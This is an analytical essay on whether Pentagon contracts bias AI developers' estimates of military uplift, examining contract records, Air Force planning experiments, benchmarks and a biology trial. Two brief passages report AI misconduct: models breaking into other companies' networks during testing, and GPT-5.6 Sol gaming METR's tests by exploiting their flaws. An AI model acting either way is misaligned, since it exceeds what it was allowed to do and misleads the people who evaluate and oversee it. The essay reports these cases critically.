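# Does defense revenue make AI developers understate or overstate military uplift?

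## The contracts, and the judgment that developers are paid to give

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models also sell them to armed forces. In the summer of 2025, four American developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed agreements with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has since begun to call the Department of War) to build prototypes for uses that include "warfighting". The same companies test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, and tell governments what to expect from future models. OpenAI, for example, sells its models to the Pentagon for warfighting and also advises the Pentagon and the public on how dangerous those models are.

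Money from the sales could bias the advice in either direction. A developer might understate what its models add to military power so that nobody restricts the sale, or overstate it to win the next contract, justify secrecy, or obtain rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

Military uplift is how much more a military actor can do with an AI model than without it. The actor may be the paying customer, or it may be an enemy state or armed group that has obtained the model. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, which is the people, tools and time the work takes without the model. If ten analysts with their usual software need two days to sort a week's intelligence reports, and the same ten need one day with a model's help, the uplift is one day relative to that baseline.

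The developer understates uplift if it publishes an estimate below what the evidence supports, such as a saving of two hours, and overstates it if the estimate is above what the evidence supports, such as a day and a half. Neither word implies a lie, since careless testing can also produce a wrong figure.

Developers make many of these judgments under a frontier safety framework, a company's policy that names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds one. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models.) A capability threshold is the level at which the framework requires new safeguards, so an estimate just below it spares the company some trouble and expense. Military customers often want the same capabilities, such as skill at finding flaws in software. In *OpenAI*, a short item for Bloomberg Government, Coulton (2025) reported in December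 that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk while also strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work.

Defense revenue is the money a developer receives or expects from armed forces and intelligence agencies, directly or through contractors. In the 2025 contracts, the amount expected is much larger than the amount received.

### The awards of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the four agreements on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). It described the work as "agentic AI workflows", meaning software in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little supervision. Doug Matty, the office's head, said the military would use it in the "warfighting domain", intelligence, and ordinary business systems. The office also praised the companies for their work on the risks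 and benefits of frontier AI, so the Pentagon was interested in their judgment as well as their software.

The $200 million is the most that the Pentagon may spend under each agreement, and for OpenAI, at least, it has committed far less. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal procurement records, lists the start of OpenAI's agreement as 16 June 2025, a month before the joint announcement. The Pentagon legally committed $1,999,998 at the time of the award. The total was still about $2 million, or one percent of the ceiling, when officials last updated the record on 31 March 2026. The same record shows that the Pentagon later moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. This extended the agreement to two years, the term that The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* gave for all four companies.

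In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the independent journalist Poulson pointed out the same gap between a contract's ceiling and the amount committed. He also found a separate $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI trained staff at US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, to use AI platforms. That contract had paid OpenAI roughly 75 percent more than the famous "$200 million" agreement, yet almost nobody had written about it. Poulson attributes this partly to the Pentagon's preference for "other transaction agreements" for AI work. These agreements fall outside the normal federal procurement rules, and agencies don't have to disclose them on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. Public records are therefore an incomplete basis for comparing a developer's claims with its defense revenue.

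Even the full ceiling, $100 million a year over two years, would be small for these companies. Poulson cites a Financial Times report, which relied on an investor, that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue had reached $19 billion by March 2026. The Pentagon agreement could therefore supply about half of one percent of the company's revenue. If contracts of this size bias anyone's judgment, it is probably because of what the company hopes will follow rather than the sums already paid.

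The Pentagon and OpenAI also described the work differently. In its notice of the OpenAI award, which HigherGov reproduces, the Pentagon wrote of "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's announcement of the same contract said it would help the department transform its "administrative operations", with examples including health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchases, and cyber defense. Both descriptions can be true of a contract with many parts, and neither is an estimate of uplift. But someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would have thought the contract was mainly for administrative software, with some network security, and not for warfighting.

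Anthropic said more about its own agreement. It promised to prototype capabilities that "advance U.S. national security" and mentioned its Claude Gov models. These are government variants, versions of a model that a developer supplies to government customers, often with fewer refusals than the public version. Government variants make uplift harder to judge, because a test of the public model may reveal little about the one soldiers use.

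### The classified networks, May 2026

The 2025 agreements were for prototypes. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Press accounts give the number of companies as seven or eight because the department named seven in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it had absorbed xAI.

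All eight are allowed to deploy on networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. The stated purpose is "lawful operational use", which could cover anything the law does not forbid. Anthropic is not among them, having fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on how the military could use its models. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to ending its classified use of those models.

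Not all eight companies have their own model to judge. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies when he explained the deals on television. Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not yet released a model to the public. The possible conflict between selling models and judging them is strongest for OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's xAI, which were also part of the 2025 agreements.

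Very little is public about the contract terms. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling details, and the department did not disclose what it was paying, if anything. In July, US Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to complain that the Pentagon had released "virtually no details". Warren (2026) asked for the full contract language. She also asked whether it was the same for all eight companies and what tests the Pentagon itself runs to compare different suppliers' models on a given task.

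Her letter makes another point relevant to uplift. The Pentagon had cited usage counts as evidence that its use of AI was succeeding: more than 1.3 million people on its GenAI.mil platform in five months, tens of millions of prompts, and hundreds of thousands of agents. These counts measure activity but don't show whether the people using the platform got more done. The department also said that staff were cutting many tasks "from months to days", which would be a very large uplift if it held up. But it named no task, gave no baseline and described no measurement, and it had its own reasons to report success, having just announced an "AI-first fighting force".

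### What the released papers require

The fullest public account of the terms is *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026 by The Intercept, an investigative news site. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract paperwork by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The article draws on the 2025 agreements with all four developers, later amendments, and OpenAI's contract for classified networks. The government had not yet handed over the equivalent contracts for the other companies.

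The Pentagon's 2025 agreements require the companies to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". This is close to a definition of military uplift.

The agreements go well beyond software. All four contain a provision on information sharing, which sets up an exchange in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies:

- benchmark datasets for defense uses, a benchmark being a fixed set of tasks on which testers score a model
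- briefings on military missions and threats
- its plans and strategies for adopting AI

The datasets and briefings matter for measurement as well as for product development. Measuring what a model adds to a military task requires knowing the task and how people do it today, and an AI company would not ordinarily know either. The datasets and briefings could fill that gap. But a company that has the test can train its model toward it, deliberately or not, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the model would handle a new problem. The passages that The Intercept quotes do not make clear whether the Pentagon keeps any test data to itself.

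In return, the companies are to comment on the Pentagon's strategy for frontier AI and brief officials on how well their models perform, on current and likely uses, and on "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis in a meeting room. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible deployment.

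Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first time anyone had spelled out the extent of the collaboration. The collaboration has since widened. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, about the classified contract of February 2026, that the Pentagon planned a working group of leaders from the frontier developers, cloud providers and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. The group was to discuss emerging AI capabilities, among other subjects, and OpenAI said it would take part.

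The government blacked out a good deal of the released material. As the project grew, the Pentagon added items to its purchase list, and officials removed the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Under OpenAI's contract of 27 February 2026, company engineers may work alongside the military in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Its "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked out. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no section of that name, though their classified contracts may have one.

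The government also redacted the section of the February contract that would help most with the question of uplift, leaving only its heading, on the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of OpenAI's models for national security. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) shows the same section in readable form, from another version of the contract that OpenAI and the Pentagon call a draft. That version calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". Neither article quotes a passage on how to measure what the models add to a military task.

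### Paying the seller to forecast the danger

The 2025 agreements require the companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", and this item bears on the question of bias more directly than the rest. The companies must predict what could go wrong with upcoming AI models, including their own, and think of ways someone could use them to do harm. The Pentagon's stated reason in the contracts for asking frontier developers is that they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of technology, and can therefore help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

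So the customer pays the seller to forecast the risks of the seller's own product. A suspicious customer can check a benchmark score by running the test again, but a forecast about an unreleased model is much harder to check because only the developer has the model. The forecast also arrives before officials decide whether to buy the next model, what safeguards to demand, and how much to worry about a rival country's progress. The officials who read it work for the department that will decide on the developer's next contract.

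None of this shows whether a developer's forecast would lean high or low. A developer that predicts AI will help attackers much more is warning of a danger, but it is also advertising its next model to a customer that fears being left behind. A developer that predicts modest progress reassures officials who wonder whether the product is safe to field. The word "risk" adds confusion because it covers both the chance that a model will work very well for an enemy and the chance that it will fail in American hands, and only the first is about military uplift. A company could exaggerate the enemy's gain while playing down its own product's failures, and both errors would help it sell.

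Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She also called it a "subversion of democratic processes" because it lets private companies settle questions on which lives depend. She thinks developers' forecasts so far offer little evidence and lean toward risks that flatter the developers, such as an AI arms race or a threat to human existence. She wants the public to rely on independent assessment instead.

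Soon after the 2025 awards, Khlaaf had made a related complaint in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*. She said independent checks on a supplier's claims have always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and noted that the awards had moved faster than such checks normally allow. Based on the published test results, she thought the four companies' models would probably fall short of what the military expects of systems in critical roles.

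Khlaaf's two complaints are compatible, since together they describe companies that talk up distant and dramatic dangers while their models' ordinary unreliability goes unexamined. They are weaker evidence of whether developers understate or overstate military uplift, because The Intercept's article gives no particular forecast that she thinks exaggerated and no independent figure to compare one with. She does point to incidents, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing, and she questions whether such companies are fit to help design safeguards. Those incidents are good evidence of poor control. But because the models did break in, the incidents also count somewhat against the idea that talk of powerful and dangerous models is mostly self-promotion.

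A conflict of interest is a reason to check a judgment, but it does not show that the judgment is wrong, let alone in which direction. The Intercept's article quotes the forecasting clause but no forecast that a company delivered under it, so outsiders cannot yet compare any of the forecasts with what happened later.

There is also a fair case for asking the developers, and the Pentagon's stated reason covers most of it. Developers know their unreleased models better than anyone else. They see test results before the public knows a model exists, and they know how much computing power and which new training methods they are about to use. OpenAI could warn in December 2025 about future models because it was building them. An independent assessor without access to those models would have had to guess from older ones. If the Pentagon refused to ask developers because it was concerned about bias,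 it would know less about the near future than its own suppliers, and might well know less than a foreign government with its own developers.

This argument is sound but incomplete, because uplift also depends on what soldiers do with the model and what they could have done without it, and the developer may be badly informed about both. After an American airstrike on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran killed 120 schoolchildren, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in the attack. According to The Intercept, he said he did not know. A developer in that position cannot say much about what its model added to an operation, even though it can estimate what the model does in a test.

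The Pentagon can ask developers for forecasts and also check them. Most of Khlaaf's objection would no longer apply if someone with access and no stake in the sale tested the forecasts against the models. That takes people and time inside the Pentagon. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the department had recently halved the size of its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of new military systems.

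## Stating exactly what a claim of military uplift says

Nobody can check a developer's estimate of military uplift until the developer says exactly what the estimate covers. Suppose one company says in the same month that its model gives American planners a large advantage, that it adds little to what a terrorist cell could already do, and that it is too unreliable to control a weapon. These statements could all be correct, because they concern different people doing different work. They don't by themselves show that the company is praising the product to the Pentagon and playing it down to regulators. Similarly, Dario Amodei's statement that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons doesn't contradict Anthropic's sale of those models for other military work.

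A complete claim of uplift fixes five things:

- Who gains: the country's own forces, a rival state or a small group. A model that explains basic chemistry helps a group without a chemist and does nothing for an army that employs thousands.
- The task, including the conditions in which people do it. A targeting model trained on forest images may misidentify vehicles in a desert, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out.
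- The baseline. It is easier to beat a staff with paper maps than one with good planning software.
- How much human checking the output gets before anyone acts on it.
- The version of the model, including its refusals and the tools it can use.

People often describe the fourth item with a phrase such as "human in the loop". Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this label is too vague to describe how military systems behave. Their example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into. During a mission, it may switch between waiting for a person's approval and acting by itself. A useful claim would specify how many minutes a person spends on each of the system's proposals and whether that person can reject it.

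A complete version of the Pentagon's "from months to days" claim would be specific enough to test. An invented example is that ten logistics officers using the May 2026 government variant of a named model draft a supply plan in two days, while ten similar officers using their usual software take two weeks, and a senior officer reads every page of both plans.

### The arithmetic of 95 percent

Suppose a planning aid produces a sound plan 95 percent of the time. An officer needs four hours to write a plan by hand and half an hour to check one. She checks every plan the aid produces and rewrites the bad ones from scratch. Her average time is 0.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes, so the aid saves her more than three hours per plan.

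More generally, let *h* be the time to write a plan by hand, *k* the time to check one, and *p* the probability that the aid gets it right. The aid saves time on average whenever *k* + (1 − *p*)*h* is less than *h*, which simplifies to *k* < *ph*. In this example, she saves time if checking takes less than 3 hours and 48 minutes, so even a mediocre aid can be very useful to someone who checks its work.

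If the same model acted alone in 1,000 engagements (single uses of force against a target), it would err about 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 times, and some of those errors could be attacks on the wrong people. To reduce the expected number of errors to one, the model would have to be right 99.9 percent of the time.

Army leaders hope units will be able to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour, according to Probasco (2024) in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). If the targeting team she describes, of about 20 people, had to check every decision, each decision would get about 72 seconds of one person's time. Reviewers who caught nine errors in ten would still miss five of the 50 errors, and hurried reviewers would probably catch fewer.

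"Very useful" and "not reliable enough" also rest on different comparisons, because uplift is measured against a baseline and reliability against a set standard. If human crews made 80 errors in 1,000 engagements, a model that made 50 would be an improvement even when acting alone, but it might still fall far short of what the law or the public would accept. *Off Target* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says both that frontier AI could give decisive advantages in intelligence analysis and operational planning and that many national security uses will have little or no tolerance for unreliability.

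A developer can therefore tell a buyer about the hours saved and a critic about the 50 errors without saying anything false. An outsider can test for bias by asking, in both cases, for the error rate and the amount of checking assumed. If the developer gives the buyer and the critic different error rates for the same model and task, it needs to explain at least one of them.

### What the armed forces have measured

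Most published figures for military benefit come from the organizations that want the tools. The best-known figure, which predates the current contracts, appears in Probasco's study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. This software gathers satellite and other sensor data, uses computer vision to highlight possible targets, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. Probasco reported that about 20 people using it could match an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

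That would be a hundredfold saving in people. But her team did not run a trial. To study how the Army got the software built, it interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Her team doesn't say what measure of performance the two cells shared. The older cell worked in a real war, while the Corps trained on simulated and practice targets and had the benefit of roughly two decades of improvements in computers and networks. Maven also made two changes that would save labor without any AI. It gave artillery staff direct access to satellite data they had previously struggled to get, and it replaced a manual approval process with a digital one.

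Probasco's center was not selling the system, but the Corps was the system's main user and the unit whose performance was being assessed, and many of her other interviewees had helped build the system. Her study does include some unflattering evidence, such as soldiers turning algorithms off when they noticed accuracy dropping. This suggests that the benefit depended on people who knew when to distrust the software.

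The US Air Force has come closer to running an experiment. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, software companies build planning tools, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of military crews. The team that leads the series is also developing the Air Force's future battle management system, so it is a potential customer for the tools it tests.

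In the second event, in 2025, the task was to match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) cites Major General Robert Claude as saying that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That makes the tools about 400 times faster per plan. In the first event, the Air Force had claimed a sevenfold gain with no more mistakes than humans made.

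The 400-fold figure excludes the time needed to check the plans. Claude said that some of the machine's plans would not have worked and that a person would have to keep reviewing them "for the foreseeable future". Suppose each review takes two minutes. Ten reviewed plans then take a little over 20 minutes, and the advantage over the human staff shrinks from 400-fold to about 2.6-fold, or 3.6-fold if the human plans need the same review. The real advantage could be smaller still, because Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor in particular weather, and finding them takes time and expertise.

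Henley described the same event differently in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, written for the service's public affairs office. She reported that the machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, with accuracy "on par" with people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to read one company's output. Henley also reported that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and that one adjustment would have raised the rate above 90 percent. Her account and Claude's are compatible if the human crews were also making a lot of mistakes.

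The next event suggests that they were. In DASH 3, held in September 2025 with Canadian and British participants, crews and machines drew up full courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable. The machines were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable.

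The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for the human crews in general. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or between the average tool and the average crew. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training and an hour to solve them. The crews worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they knew. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the briefing data beforehand so that its software could read it. Henley's article doesn't mention the crews' unfamiliarity with the problems or the company's preparation.

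Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. If software got each step right 97 percent of the time, and errors were independent, it would get all 13 right about 67 percent of the time (0.97 to the 13th power). At 95 percent per step, it would get all 13 right about half the time.

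Readers can learn even less from DASH's figures about the developers with the large Pentagon agreements. The Air Force did not identify the companies in DASH 3, so readers can't tell whether any of the results came from a frontier model. The claim is therefore missing its fifth item, the version of the model.

A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, combined tools for three planning functions. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes an Air Force captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six with the tool. But the team had also practiced for a week, and the developers, who sat directly behind the operators, had been changing the software in response to their comments. Comparing the same people before and after can't separate those effects. The operators were also officially evaluating tools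 they had helped to shape.

In DefenseScoop's July coverage of the experiment, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund already reported a significant acceleration in decisions, though he said the data analysis was still "ongoing". The Air Force finished another DASH event in September. One purpose was to validate a faster way to buy such software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The published account contains no performance figures.

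The results may still be accurate, since a fivefold gain on a narrow planning task is believable and the Air Force has good reason to want tools that work. But it also has a budget to justify, so its figures are weak evidence for testing a developer's claim of large uplift.

### Testing the model without the staff

Another approach is to grade a model's work directly. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the stage of military planning in which a staff reads all the available documents and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief. In one crisis, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while secretly preparing plans for regime change, and a good brief has to recognize that the two must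 be kept separate.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58 percent for points stated in a single document and 33 percent for judgments that a planner would have to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions. A busy officer is less likely to notice an omission than a wrong sentence, which weakens the assumption that human checking will catch the model's errors. Each brief also contained three to five errors that the experts had listed in advance as harmful.

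The results do not establish that military uplift is low, because the benchmark has no human-written briefs for comparison. Nobody knows whether a real staff with the same packet and 3,000-word limit would score 50 percent or 90, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say they have not calibrated the scores against people. Even a brief missing a third of its points could save an officer several hours as a first draft.

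The fifth item of the claim matters here too. A content filter cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence while Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's public models, was writing them, and the graders scored the fragments. Without those nine, the model scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A government variant might have finished all of them. The scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. The testers gave each model one prompt and, where they could choose, a medium level of reasoning effort. A contractor building a planning product would put more effort into elicitation.

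Most of the authors work for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include its Defense Llama, a system for command and targeting, in their list of military AI. Because Scale AI builds specialized military products, it has some interest in showing that general models fall short, but it published the scenarios, the requirements and every graded brief, so others can check the results.

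*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) has the opposite gap. It had four Brazilian Air Force image analysts write a reconnaissance report by hand and compared their results with those of models running on a laptop without an internet connection. This provides a human baseline, but the study doesn't yet measure uplift because the analysts haven't worked with the AI. The researchers plan to add an AI-assisted condition, although four analysts would be too few for a firm answer.

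### What a controlled trial looks like

Biology has the kind of study that the military literature lacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people judging success did not know which group each participant was in.

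Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

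The AI group did better on other outcomes. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, and at 21 of 22 monitored steps a larger share of the AI group had got that far. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer could truthfully quote the main result as no significant uplift to make the effect look small, or quote the 1.4 to make it look large. The advance registration shows which number the researchers had promised to treat as the main one.

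The trial also shows why benchmark scores are a poor substitute for measuring uplift directly. Models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences and reagents from them, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The result applies to novices using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about uplift for trained military staff using the much stronger models of late 2026.

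No armed force appears to have published an equivalent trial, one that randomly assigns military staff to work with or without a named frontier model and measures how well they do a military task. DASH 2 came nearest, since its final demonstrations compared human-only crews with crews using the tools. But in its account, the Air Force doesn't mention random assignment or say how many people took part, and the headline figures are for the machines' output. Independent cyber tests are more rigorous, but they mostly measure what a model can do alone. An armed force could run such a trial during an ordinary staff exercise without publishing secrets about its plans, and the US military may have run one privately.

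### How much room the scoring leaves

Even a carefully specified test leaves choices about scoring. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. In June 2026 it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

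METR got the lowest figure by counting cheating as failure and the highest by counting it as success. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same tests. METR published the range and did not regard the figures as robust. A developer could quote only one of them, accurately, and still give a customer or a regulator a badly wrong idea of the model.

Whether to count a run in which the model cheated as a failure depends on the claim. For a planning aid, it should count as one, because the officer still has no plan. For cyberattacks the answer is less obvious, since finding an unintended way through a computer system is much of what an attacker does. Even so, the 270 hours would not measure skill at hacking, because the model may have exploited a weakness in the test that no real target has. Someone making a claim about cyber uplift would need to count those runs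 separately and say what the model did in them.

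## What a developer gains from a low figure and from a high one

The Pentagon agreements of 2025 have become even smaller relative to the developers' fast-growing revenue. So if a developer skews its estimate of military uplift for money, that money would come mostly from sources other than these agreements.

### The contracts against company revenue

At its ceiling of $200 million, each agreement is worth about $100 million a year. That is about 1 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). Anthropic was smaller at the time. It took in $787 million in the quarter to June 2025, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). At that rate, it would take in about $3.1 billion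 a year, so its agreement could have supplied about 3 percent of its revenue.

When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in February 2026, Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $14 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that it was $81 billion at the end of October. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives $50 billion for OpenAI in October, but this figure is less certain because it comes from a single Reuters source describing what OpenAI told investors.

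xAI is harder to isolate because SpaceX absorbed it. The investor Tunguz (2026) took revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 for SpaceX's AI segment from the company's stock-market filing, but that segment includes advertising and subscriptions on the social network X.

| Company and date | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, mid-2025 | $3.1 billion | 3.2% |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | 1.0% |
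| xAI and X, 2025 | $3.2 billion | 3.1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.1% |

The last row is hypothetical, since Anthropic had lost its agreement by then. Google's share was tiny from the start because its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024.

All of these percentages use the ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a procurement record last updated in August 2025, shows that the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to Anthropic, as it did to OpenAI. Anthropic takes in that much in about 13 minutes at its October run rate.

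Stock-market filings fill some of the gaps in the procurement records. A company must file a prospectus (in the United States, Form S-1) before selling shares to the public, and two of these companies have now done so. Anthropic disclosed that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. One percent of its 2025 revenue would be about $46 million. One percent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.24 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), would be $332 million. Government contracts could therefore still be worth a fair amount in absolute terms, and the disclosed share may not include what defense contractors pay for Claude.

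SpaceX is the exception. 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026) reports that the US government supplied 20.9 percent of the company's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025. That is about $3.9 billion, or 39 times the yearly ceiling of the xAI agreement, and no other customer accounted for more than a tenth of revenue. Very little of the government revenue can have come from language models. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) describes rocket launches for the military and NASA, and Starshield, a satellite network built for government customers. But if an xAI estimate annoyed the Pentagon, SpaceX would have much more business at risk than the xAI agreement.

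### The larger stakes

A developer may care more about future contracts than current ones. Fortune (2026) put federal technology spending at about $140 billion a year, of which AI was a small part. A supplier that won 1 percent of the total would earn about $1.4 billion a year, 14 times the yearly ceiling of a 2025 agreement.

The developers have priced their products as though they expect this market to grow. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, announced a "OneGov" deal under which Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Under the later OneGov agreement with OpenAI, agencies pay a discounted price based on usage, according to GSA. OpenAI wrote that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT and that the new terms made a public workforce of about 23 million eligible.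 A claim that the software saves weeks of work can bring in revenue directly when agencies pay by use, though it doesn't change what they pay under a $1 deal. OpenAI's announcement included several such claims, for example that Georgia's tax department now digitizes a form in 15 minutes instead of up to two weeks.

Anthropic's case suggests how much revenue a developer could lose if it is excluded from defense work. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from defense contracts. In March 2026, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a federal court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk. He said the loss across the whole business could be "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm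 reputation*.

The larger number reflects the risk that other customers would leave too. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that companies with government contracts may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in that work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Some might decide it is simpler to buy from someone else.

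Rao's figures were estimates. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that Anthropic was asking the judge to act quickly, and a large threatened loss supported that request. Revenue then rose by 47 percent between the second and third quarters. The rise doesn't prove Rao wrong, because revenue might have risen faster without the dispute, and a California court ruled for Anthropic in August. But it is a reason not to treat "multiple billions" as a measured loss.

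The government punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use, not for any estimate of uplift, so the lesson for other suppliers is only indirect. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reads the September appeals court ruling against Anthropic as giving weight to the company's doubts about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy. A supplier that noticed this might become more reluctant to tell the Pentagon that a model adds little or fails often. By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows away from Anthropic, according to a department post reported by Fortune (2026), so rivals could see both the penalty and the business it freed up.

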